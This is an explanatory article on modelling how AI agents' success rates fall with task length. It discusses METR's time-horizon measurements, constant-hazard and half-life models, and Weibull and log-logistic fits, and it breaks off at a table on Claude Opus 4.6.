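# Can a general theory predict how reliably AI agents complete long tasks?

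## What a theory of agent reliability would predict

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps without a person directing each one, usually with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Agents fail more often on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%.

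If the decline in agents' reliability on longer tasks follows a law, someone who had observed an agent on one-hour tasks could calculate its chance of completing a forty-hour task. This would be useful because running a forty-hour test many times is slow. Much of the evidence and vocabulary comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit organisation that tests what AI models can do.

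### One task, step by step

In METR's munge_data task, the agent receives data files in one format and examples of the same data in another. It has to infer the conversion rules from the examples and write a program that applies them. Skilled people take about 56 minutes.

A run is one attempt at such a task, from the first instruction to the final score. A step is one unit of work within the run. For munge_data, the natural unit is a tool call, which is one command the agent sends to the computer and the output that comes back. In one run, the agent might list the files, open a few pairs of examples and guess the rules. It writes a program, tries it on the examples and finds that three outputs are wrong because it has misread how the lists nest. It rewrites that part, tests again and submits. A scoring program then records a pass or a fail.

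The agent in this story made a real mistake and passed anyway. Its final score holds no trace of the mistake.

Other studies count steps differently. In some experiments a step is one update of a running total, so a hundred steps can be a page of sums in one study and an afternoon of programming in another. Studies also differ in their scaffold, the software that supplies the model's tools and memory and runs it in a loop.

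### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a second or two, and the longest take up to 30 hours.

METR first measured how long the tasks take people. For the longer tasks, it hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and paid them bonuses for finishing, and for finishing fast. A task's length is the geometric mean of people's times on successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would the ordinary mean. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. Where the scoring program gave a graded score, Kwa and colleagues set a threshold at roughly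 human performance and counted any score above it as a success. Finally, they fitted an S-shaped curve to each agent's pass rates against the logarithm of task length.

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The 80% horizon, where the same curve crosses 80%, was four to six times shorter.

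A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a human, not how long an agent can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR regards a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes the next problem. Controlled experiments often lengthen a task by repeating one small operation many times, so a law that holds in those experiments may not hold for METR's tasks.

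In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, up from 14 in the earlier suite. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. The horizons of older models changed under the new suite: GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Most of the change came from the different tasks and from noise between runs. METR's current values differ again because it corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026. Since a horizon depends on the suite as well as the agent, a theory that predicts horizons would have to account for both.

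METR has since added to the measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes the additions as far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The 228 tasks remain important because METR publishes their data and outsiders have analysed it.

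### How good is the ruler?

Everything here depends on human time, which is a rough measure. Of 558 attempts that people made on the longer tasks in the original suite, 286 succeeded. METR leaves the failures out when it calculates task lengths, reasonably, because many contractors gave up for reasons that would not apply to a machine. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included them in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, horizons rose by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variant.

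That is more reassuring about progress over time than about how success declines with task length. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape. If the factor grows with task length, the shape changes too, and METR has hardly any measured human times for its longest tasks, where the error would be largest.

Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty on short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with 26 AI systems and estimated from the data how human time converts into difficulty for an AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Kwa and colleagues may have found part of the reason when they watched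 50 recordings of people at work. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. It is 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks.

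Two of the limits in the note matter for any law of reliability. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. If an agent gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted curve can tilt in a way that lowers its 80% horizon. The data also can't be used to fit a 99% horizon, even though some work is not worth handing to an agent that succeeds less than 98% of the time. Fitting one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

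### Success curves and hazard rates

An agent's success rate is the share of its runs that pass. Its success curve plots that rate for tasks of different lengths. The hazard rate, which describes how steeply the curve falls, is the chance of failing in the next unit of length, given no failure so far. If S(t) is the success rate on tasks t hours long, the hazard over the next hour is 1 − S(t + 1)/S(t).

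Here are two invented agents.

| Task length (skilled-human time) | Agent A: success | Agent A: hazard over the last hour | Agent B: success | Agent B: hazard over the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 20% | 65% | 35% |
| 2 hours | 64% | 20% | 57% | 12% |
| 3 hours | 51% | 20% | 51% | 11% |
| 4 hours | 41% | 20% | 47% | 8% |

Agent A loses a fifth of its remaining successes with each added hour of task length, as in the constant-hazard model, where success falls exponentially with length. Agent B does badly even on short tasks, but its success rate then declines slowly as tasks get longer. Both have a 50% horizon of a little over three hours, so the usual headline number would hardly distinguish them. But A is much better for one-hour jobs. At ten hours, A would succeed about 11% of the time, while B would succeed more than a quarter of the time if its hazard stayed at 8%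 per hour. Extrapolating to other task lengths requires the hazard rate, which the 50% horizon does not provide.

The phrase "given no failure so far" comes from survival analysis, where statisticians follow a group of patients and record when each one dies. Nobody has tracked when agents fail during METR's tasks in this way. The three-hour tasks are different from the two-hour ones, and the scoring program checks only the final result. A hazard rate calculated from a success curve is therefore a ratio between results on different tasks. It may rise because errors pile up, or because the longer tasks require something the agent never knew how to do.

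The within-run error rate is the chance of an error at a given step of a single run. To measure it, a researcher has to read the transcript or use a task in which the right answer after every step is known. It can be high while the success rate is also high, as long as the agent catches its mistakes or the task tolerates them. Most of METR's tasks do tolerate them, and Kwa and colleagues list this among the ways their suite differs from real work, where one mistake can make the whole task fail. The error rate can also be tiny in a run that fails, for example when an agent chooses a hopeless approach at step 3 and carries it out flawlessly for another two hundred steps.

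A falling hazard rate on a success curve is not evidence that an agent makes fewer errors as it works. The error rate can also rise within runs without the hazard rate rising between tasks.

### Average success and consistency

An agent with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks might have an even chance of solving each one, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the rest. For someone who wants to automate the same two-hour job every morning, the first kind of agent would fail about half the time, while the second would either always succeed or always fail.

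Pass^k, the chance that all k runs at a task succeed, distinguishes an agent that has a 50% chance on every task from one that always solves the same half of the tasks. It is easily confused with pass@k, the chance that at least one run succeeds. If the agent's chance on task i is pᵢ and its runs are independent, pass^k is the average of pᵢᵏ over the tasks. For six runs, the first agent scores 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, and the second scores 50%.

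Real agents fall between these two cases. METR's page on time horizons reports results for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range around the agent's 50% horizon. GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^k over the handful of runs METR makes per task was therefore about one in three. If each run had been an independent coin toss, it would have been near 2%. Most of what looks like chance in the average came from which task the agent was given.

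This is good news for someone who can find out which third a job belongs to. The average success rate will not tell them.

### Three meanings of "predictable"

A claim that agent reliability is predictable may mean that a model fits existing results, that it holds for new agents or tasks, or that it explains why agents succeed or fail. Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. For example, harbours had usable tide tables centuries before anyone had a theory to explain the tides.

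Fit is the least demanding test, since a curve only has to pass close to the data already collected. Kwa and colleagues averaged success on each task over all their models and regressed it on the logarithm of the time humans take. The line accounted for roughly 80% of the variation between tasks. This establishes a strong regularity but does little to distinguish between candidate laws, because curves with quite different tails can run close together through the middle of the data, where most of the tasks are. A curve with more adjustable parameters will also fit at least as well as a simpler special case of itself, whether or not it is closer to the truth.

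Transfer is a more demanding test, because a law fitted on some tasks or models has to predict results on others that were not used in the fitting. Fithian ran a mild version of this test when he scored his more flexible curve on held-out data and found that it predicted better than METR's. Kwa and colleagues ran a harder but very small one, giving GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 five real issues from METR's own code repository and comparing the results with the success curves from the main suite. The agents did about as well as the curves implied when the length of an issue was measured by the time an outside contractor needed, but worse when it was measured by the time the repository's maintainers needed. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster, and on one issue a maintainer took 5 minutes while a contractor took 81. Five issues are too few to confirm much, but they show that a law stated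 in human hours has to specify in advance whose hours to use.

A theory of why agents fail has to predict how much the failure rate would change if an engineer intervened, such as by deleting an agent's earlier mistakes from its context, giving it a way to test its own work, or splitting a long job into ten short ones. A curve of success rate against task length is not enough to predict these effects. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) offers the beginning of an explanation, which is that agents seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with any single action. That may well be right, but the curve cannot establish it, because longer tasks also require more separate skills, and an agent that lacked a few of them would show the same decline.

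Transcripts give more direct evidence of why agents fail. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by o1. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of the GPT-4 model's failures and only 2 of o1's, while giving up too early accounted for 8 and 16. The comparison is loose because o1 was failing at harder tasks. Still, a remedy for repetition would have helped the GPT-4 model far more than o1, and the two models' success curves would not have shown this.

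METR ran into the same gap when it moved its evaluations to new software in January 2026. It tested five models on the same tasks under the old and new scaffolds. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old one, and the other three showed no significant difference. METR concluded that those two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold "for some reason". A theory that explained the mechanism could have predicted which models would do worse after the move, and roughly by how much.

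## Independent errors at a constant rate

The simplest explanation for the decline is that an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake at every step, so a longer task gives it more chances to fail. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, used this idea to argue that language models cannot be trusted with long answers, while others have used it to argue that tiny improvements in accuracy will let models do much longer tasks.

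### The five premises

Suppose an agent has to enter 100 invoices in a ledger, and a scoring program then checks whether the closing balance is right. The agent enters a wrong amount for 1% of invoices. Five premises are enough to calculate its chance of passing.

1. Every step is necessary. Each invoice affects the balance, so one wrong entry fails the task, and two wrong entries never cancel out.
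2. Errors are independent. A mistake on the tenth invoice makes a mistake on the eleventh neither more nor less likely.
3. The error rate is constant. The ninetieth invoice is no riskier than the first.
4. The agent repairs nothing. It never rereads the ledger.
5. Task length counts the steps. A job twice as long has twice as many invoices.

If the error rate is e, the agent gets the first invoice right with probability 1 − e. Because errors are independent, it gets the first two right with probability (1 − e)², and all n invoices right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At a 1% error rate, the probability of getting 100 invoices right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 200 invoices, it is about 13%.

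The constant-hazard model assumes that an agent makes errors independently and at a constant rate. The agent's half-life, the number of steps over which its success rate halves, is 69 steps at a 1% error rate per step and 693 steps at 0.1%.

### LeCun's argument about tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) treated each token as a step. He pictured all possible token sequences as a branching tree, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the smaller tree, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He concluded that models of this kind are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

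The Harvard slide did not mention independence. LeCun added "assuming independence of errors" to the same slide for a seminar at New York University (LeCun, 2025, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*). He also called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

How bad the problem is depends on e, and LeCun's slides give no value for it. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that a 1% error rate would give a half-life of about 70 tokens, and a 0.1% rate would give about 700. Seventy tokens is a short paragraph. Language models write working programs many times longer, so either e is much smaller than 1% or some of the premises are false. If a model's 2,000-token programs work half the time, the formula implies an error rate of about 0.035% per token.

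LeCun's tree also affects what counts as an error. If a model writes a wrong figure but corrects it in the next sentence, and the reader accepts a corrected answer, the model never left the tree of correct answers, because a correct ending was still possible. The premise about repair is then true by definition, and e covers only mistakes from which no continuation can recover. Those may be far rarer than ordinary mistakes. Using the measured rate of wrong tokens as e will make the formula's result much too pessimistic.

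Fridman asked whether a model might recover from an error because the truth is well represented in its training data. LeCun said no, arguing that developers can train a model on most of the questions people commonly ask, but that there are too many rare questions for training to cover, and the model will answer those with nonsense. If he is right, e depends on the question, and no single exponential curve can describe a model across all its tasks.

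LeCun has since argued against language-model agents on different grounds. In *World Models*, his slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University (LeCun, 2026), he objects that these agents choose actions without any way to imagine the effects. The text of the slides does not contain the formula. His objection could be true even if errors did not compound, and it would predict trouble with actions whose consequences are hard to foresee, even in short tasks.

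### Small gains in accuracy and large gains in length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, borrow LeCun's premises and reach a much more optimistic conclusion. They turn the formula round to ask how long a task can be before success falls to a chosen level. Let p be the accuracy at each step, which is 1 − e, and let s be the success rate required. The horizon H is the number of steps at which pᴴ = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

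H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha and colleagues round this up to a whole number of steps. They measure the horizon in steps, whereas METR measures it by how long the task takes a human.

| Step accuracy | Success at 100 steps | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps | 2 steps | under 1 step |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
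| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 91% adds less than one step to the 50% horizon, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 35. The slope of the horizon against per-step accuracy p is ln(2) / [p × (ln p)²], which is a hundred times larger at 99% than at 90%.

This is why Sinha and colleagues think short benchmarks can give a false impression that progress is slowing. Under the formula, a 50% horizon of 64 steps requires a step accuracy of 98.9%, 128 steps requires 99.5%, and 256 steps requires 99.7%. Someone who looked only at step accuracy would see it rise by about half a percentage point and then by about a quarter, and might conclude that the models had nearly stopped improving, even though the length of task they could complete had doubled both times.

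When the error rate e is small, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69/e, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The gains look dramatic because halving a small error rate barely changes the accuracy, for example from 99% to 99.5%. The formula doesn't show how hard it is to halve the error rate again. If each halving took twice as much effort as the last, horizons would grow only in proportion to effort.

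Sinha and colleagues offer the derivation as an illustration and do not claim that real models meet its assumptions. In their experiments, per-step accuracy fell as a run went on.

### Ord's half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, applied the idea to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a person. METR's 50% horizon would then be the agent's half-life, in human minutes.

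He only needs the chance of success to depend on the total human time, however one divides the task, so the steps can differ in length and difficulty. A 60-minute task has to be as risky as six 10-minute tasks, or as a 20-minute task plus forty 1-minute tasks. If S(t) is the success rate on a task of t minutes, this means S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b), and an exponential is the only steadily declining curve that satisfies it. This is still a strong assumption, because sixty one-minute chores would have to be exactly as risky as an hour spent on one difficult bug.

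Ord drew exponential curves on METR's charts of success against task length for six agents, adjusting only the half-life. His curves fitted some agents better than METR's and others worse, and he judged them about as good overall. He preferred the exponential because it is the simplest survival curve. He reported no measure of fit and said someone should do a formal statistical comparison.

The model also predicts that every agent's 80% horizon should be about a third as long as its 50% horizon, because ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.322. METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the model predicts 19 minutes at 80%. METR's estimate at 80% was 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

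It is a weak test, because METR read both horizons off the same fitted curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also a favourable case, since the half-life model predicts a gap of about threefold between the two horizons, and the gap was usually four- to sixfold.

If the model were true, one measured horizon would determine all the others. The table lists Ord's approximate ratios and lags, and the values they would imply for an agent with a half-life of 59 minutes.

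| Success rate required | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Horizon with a 59-minute half-life | Years behind the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 19 minutes | 1 |
| 90% | 1/7 | 9 minutes | 2 |
| 99% | 1/70 | 51 seconds | 4 |
| 99.9% | 1/700 | 5 seconds | 6 |

The preprint of Ord's paper has 1/70 for the 99.9% horizon as well, which is a misprint. The formula gives about 1/693, and the version on Ord's website has the correct 1/700.

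The lags are based on METR's 2025 finding that horizons double every seven months. To complete one-hour tasks 99% of the time, an agent needs a 50% horizon of about 69 hours. Reaching that from 1 hour takes about six doublings, or three and a half years, which Ord rounds up to four. Every further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires a horizon ten times longer, which takes almost two more years. Faster doubling would shorten all the lags in proportion.

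Another rule of thumb is that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord uses it to explain why an agent that can complete a day's work may not be able to complete two days' work in a row. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord pointed out that a half-life would also explain why METR's 50% and 80% horizons were doubling at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days. If the hazard rate halves every seven months, every horizon doubles in that time. But the matching rates are not evidence for a constant hazard because, as he explains in the website version, dividing the hazard rate by the same factor at every task length stretches the success curve horizontally, whatever its shape.

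He also took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But the shape of the curve does not show that agents recover poorly. An agent that makes a mistake at 1% of steps and immediately fixes nine out of ten has the same exponential success curve, with a half-life of 693 steps, as an agent that makes a mistake at 0.1% of steps and fixes none.

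People did not fit the model. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would lower their success rate to 25% on three-hour tasks and about 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but their actual rate on twelve-hour tasks was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. Another possible explanation he gave is that the human curve pools people of different ability. Weaker people fail early and stronger people account for most of the successes on long tasks, so the pooled curve flattens even if each person has a constant hazard. Differences in task difficulty could flatten an agent's curve in the same way.

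Ord thought the hazard rate was roughly constant and that the data did not yet justify anything more complicated. He did not know whether the pattern would hold outside METR's tasks, which are scored automatically, involve no interaction with other agents and have few limits on resources. He recommended the half-life as a baseline because departures from it might indicate what agents were doing wrong. In February 2026 he added a note accepting that agents' hazard rates probably decline on longer tasks.

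### Does every step matter?

A document can contain thousands of harmless slips and still be correct. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, use this observation against LeCun's version of the argument. They divide tokens into two kinds. Key tokens depend on distant context or general knowledge, as in a factual claim, a logical operator or a change of topic. The other tokens follow from grammar and the surrounding words, so the model rarely gets them wrong, and their error rate falls as the text grows. If k of the n tokens are key, the chance of a correct output is

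(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for the rest. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement by other researchers that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend meaningfully on distant context.

This challenges the premise that every step is necessary, but it does not by itself remove the exponential decay in success. Suppose that key tokens have a 1% error rate and the rest have none. If 9% of tokens are key, the half-life rises from 69 tokens to about 770, but the probability of success still tends to zero as outputs get longer.

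Reliability avoids exponential decay only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the output. Length would then no longer measure the number of steps, or at least the steps that matter. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that key tokens do grow more slowly, arguing that even a book-length argument requires a limited number of critical decisions. Reliability depends heavily on the growth rate. Each row below assumes 9 key tokens in the first 100, a 1% error rate for key tokens and no other errors.

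| How key tokens grow with output length | Success at 100 tokens | Success at 1,000 tokens | Success at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 91% | 40% | 0.01% |
| With the square root of length | 91% | 75% | 40% |
| With the logarithm of length | 91% | 87% | 83% |
| Not at all after the first 100 | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Arbuzov and colleagues have no data showing which row of the table is right. They acknowledge that nobody has measured the three quantities together on one benchmark, and they do not fit the formula to any results. They write that their framework predicts a small and stable share of key tokens, which corresponds to the top row, where success declines exponentially.

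Their indirect evidence is also inconclusive. One system they cite compresses a model's context by 99% and loses less than 1.5% in accuracy. This suggests that a model can do without most of its input, but it doesn't show how many tokens in its output could ruin the answer. They also cite majority voting, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer wins. Voting raised scores on a set of school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points, a gain they think uniform errors could not produce. But uniform errors could produce it, because if a model gets the right answer in 40% of attempts and its wrong answers are scattered, the right answer will usually win the vote.

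The remaining tokens could also reduce success. If their error rate settled at 0.01%, success would still halve about every 6,900 tokens. For success to level off above zero, the error rate must fall fast enough that its sum over an endless output is finite. A rate that approaches zero may still fall too slowly.

The argument is weaker still when the steps are an agent's actions. Each action is made up of multiple tokens, so counting commands instead of words removes much of the predictable wording around them. The share of actions that matter could therefore be well above 9%, though some are harmless. In munge_data, opening the wrong example file wastes a moment, while misreading the conversion rules can cause the agent to fail the task. Actions may also be harder to predict, since grammar narrows down the next word of a sentence but not the next command in an unfamiliar codebase. Arbuzov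 and colleagues leave the connection to agents for future work.

For agents, it matters whether the number of critical decisions grows in proportion to the length of the task. In the invoice job it does, because every entry affects the balance. Sinha and colleagues used a similar task in their experiments, a running total in which every number affects the result. A long programming task might depend mainly on a few design choices made in the first hour. It might also be like METR's debugging tasks, where each repair exposes another problem, and then there would be critical decisions to make until the end.

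### How a false premise would change the curve

If the same share of steps in every task has no effect on the result, the curve stays exponential but has a longer half-life. In the invoice example, the half-life would double to 138 steps if half the invoices had no effect on the balance. The hazard rate would fall with task length only if longer tasks had a larger share of these steps.

Some kinds of dependence between errors change the success curve a great deal, and others don't change it at all. If every mistake is fatal, it makes no difference whether an agent becomes careless after its first mistake, because the run has already failed. But if half of an agent's runs are free of errors and the other half have a 2% error rate at each step, the agent completes 57% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if every run had the same average rate of 1%. On 300-step tasks it completes 50% instead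 of 5%. The curve drops at first and then levels off, because nearly all the surviving runs are from the error-free half.

An error rate that changes during a run directly changes the shape of the curve. If the rate starts near zero and climbs by 0.01 percentage points per step, success is 60% at 100 steps and only 1% at 300. This agent succeeds more often than the constant-rate agent on short tasks and less often on long ones. If the error rate falls instead, success drops steeply at first and then declines slowly. This may happen because the agent is most likely to go wrong while working out what the task requires.

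If an agent fixes a constant share of its mistakes immediately, its success rate still falls exponentially with task length, but with a longer half-life. The curve changes shape if the agent can also fix old mistakes later. Miranda proposes comparing the exponential with a model in which a run moves between being on track and off track. If an agent goes off track at 1% of steps and, when off track, has a 10% chance of recovering at each step, its chance of being on track, and so its success rate, would fall to about 91% and stay there however long the task is.

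The most doubtful premise for METR's data is that a task's length is proportional to its number of steps, because METR measures length in human time. Sinha and colleagues note that in real agent tasks, the plan can affect both the number of actions and the accuracy of each. Suppose a four-hour task takes an agent only twice as many steps as a one-hour task, and a nine-hour task three times as many. An agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks would then complete 64% of four-hour tasks and 51% of nine-hour ones. A constant hazard per hour would give 41% and 13%. The agent's hazard rate per human hour would fall as tasks got longer, even though its error rate per step stayed the same.

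## The shape of the success curve in METR's data

An exponential success curve has one adjustable parameter, the half-life. METR's log-logistic model and the Weibull model from survival analysis each have a second parameter that sets how steeply success declines. Analysts have fitted both models to METR's data. The results are evidence against the constant hazard that an exponential curve assumes, but they do not establish which curve should replace the exponential.

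### Three curves with the same 50% horizon

Let x be a task's length divided by the agent's 50% horizon, so that x = 2 is a task twice as long as the horizon. The success rates S under the three models are

exponential: S = 2^(−x)

Weibull: S = 2^(−x^κ)

log-logistic: S = 1 / (1 + x^β).

All three give 50% at x = 1. Statisticians usually write the Weibull as exp(−(λt)^κ), where t is the task length and λ sets the scale in place of the 50% horizon.

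When κ is 1, the Weibull distribution is the exponential, which has a constant hazard rate. If κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer. With a κ of 0.6, each doubling of task length cuts the hazard rate by about 24% and lowers the success rate from p to p^1.52, compared with p^2 under a constant hazard rate.

Under the log-logistic, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) by 2^β. The hazard falls at every length if β is 1 or less, and rises and then falls if β is above 1. METR's curve therefore cannot have a constant hazard, whatever the data.

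The value of β depends on which logarithm the analyst uses. METR reported it per doubling of task length in July 2025 and per unit of natural logarithm in March 2026. The formula above uses the March convention. Multiplying the March figure by 0.69 gives the July one. A reader who missed the change in units could conclude that the curves had become much steeper between the two dates.

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 gives it an 80% horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes. A log-logistic curve with the same two horizons has a β of 0.73.

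| Task length (skilled-human time) | Exponential | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.9% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 86% | 86% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 70% | 69% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 35% | 38% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% | 27% |
| 96 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 18% |

Between one and 12 hours, the Weibull and log-logistic curves differ by at most about one percentage point. At 96 hours, one curve is twice as high as the other. None of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 is longer than 30 hours, so the last two rows are extrapolation.

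Even with 48-hour tasks, telling the curves apart would take many tasks. If the 12-hour horizon were known exactly, distinguishing the exponential's 6% success rate from the Weibull's 20% would take about 33 independent tasks, at 5% significance and 80% power. Distinguishing 20% from 27% would take about 270, more than the whole suite contains.

### Hamilton's reanalysis

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton made the kind of formal comparison Ord had called for. He fitted a Weibull and a log-logistic curve to METR's results for each model and for people. The half-life model's exponential curve is a Weibull curve with κ = 1, so estimating κ also tests the half-life model.

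κ was below 1 for every model. Hamilton put the leading models mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and people at about 0.37. He set aside the result for GPT-2, which fails almost everything. When METR released new data in early February, he reran the analysis with Claude Opus 4.5 included and found no real change.

Hamilton found no clear link between κ and capability. Better models had a lower λ, so their curves extended to longer tasks, but the shape of the curves showed no consistent change. If this pattern held, a forecaster would need to estimate only λ for a new model, because κ would carry over from the old ones. But he warned that κ and λ are hard to estimate separately from so little data, especially for weak models that fail nearly every task. He could easily have missed a modest trend in κ.

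The Weibull and the log-logistic fitted about equally well. Each was the better fit for seven language models, and when Hamilton analysed all the models together, the log-logistic fitted slightly better. Both have two adjustable numbers, so neither had an advantage in flexibility.

Hamilton took the low values of κ to mean that agents don't accumulate errors and get better as they go on. The data don't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also give a falling hazard. Hamilton himself noted that a task's human time and its difficulty are nearly inseparable in METR's data.

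### Ord's change of mind

Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* on 4 February 2026. He wrote that agents probably don't have a half-life, and that their success rates are higher than his model implied on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and lower on shorter ones. He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since the Weibull is the more flexible curve.

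The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because every model attempted much the same tasks and their results are therefore not independent. If METR's long tasks happen to be easy for their length, κ will be too low for all the models. The claim in Ord's title about what happens as a task goes on has the same problem as Hamilton's interpretation.

Ord also described the agents' values of κ as clustered around 0.6, the bottom of the range Hamilton gave. Ord's figure therefore suggests a larger departure from his old constant-hazard model than Hamilton's range does. The difference matters for long tasks. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete 20% of 48-hour tasks if κ were 0.6, but only 9% if it were 0.9. Under a constant hazard, it would complete 6%.

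For a given horizon, a lower κ means more success on tasks longer than the horizon and less on shorter ones, so it is not better or worse in itself. If an agent with a 12-hour horizon had the human κ of 0.37, it would complete 31% of 48-hour tasks but only 76% of one-hour tasks. Ord thinks the gap between 0.37 and the agents' values indicates an important difference between people and machines, perhaps in how they recover from errors.

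METR had published a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, its highest at the time, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, below that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A Weibull passing through both horizons has a κ of about 0.48, so Ord expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human κ than earlier agents. Hamilton instead estimated that its κ was like theirs and that its λ resembled the human value. Ord could not explain this, and suggested that there was too little data on any one model.

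A mistake by METR may account for part of it. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting software penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. METR found that the penalty raised strong models' 50% horizons and generally lowered 80% horizons. Opus 4.5 had the same pattern, with a high 50% horizon and an unremarkable 80% one. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 12 hours.

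### Which curve for Claude Opus 4.6?

After correcting the mistake, METR tested how much its results depended on the choice of curve. It focused on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon at the time, so its horizon was the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks, where few results constrain the curve.

METR tried about a dozen methods. Some replaced the log-logistic formula with a Weibull or with a curve that approaches 100% more slowly on short tasks. One capped the log-logistic at 99.5%, so even the easiest task carried some risk of failure. Others used no formula and averaged or smoothed the success rates of tasks of similar length. The table shows four fits. Except for the 12-hour figure, the horizons are approximate because they are calculated back from percentages METR published for a related analysis.

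| Curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
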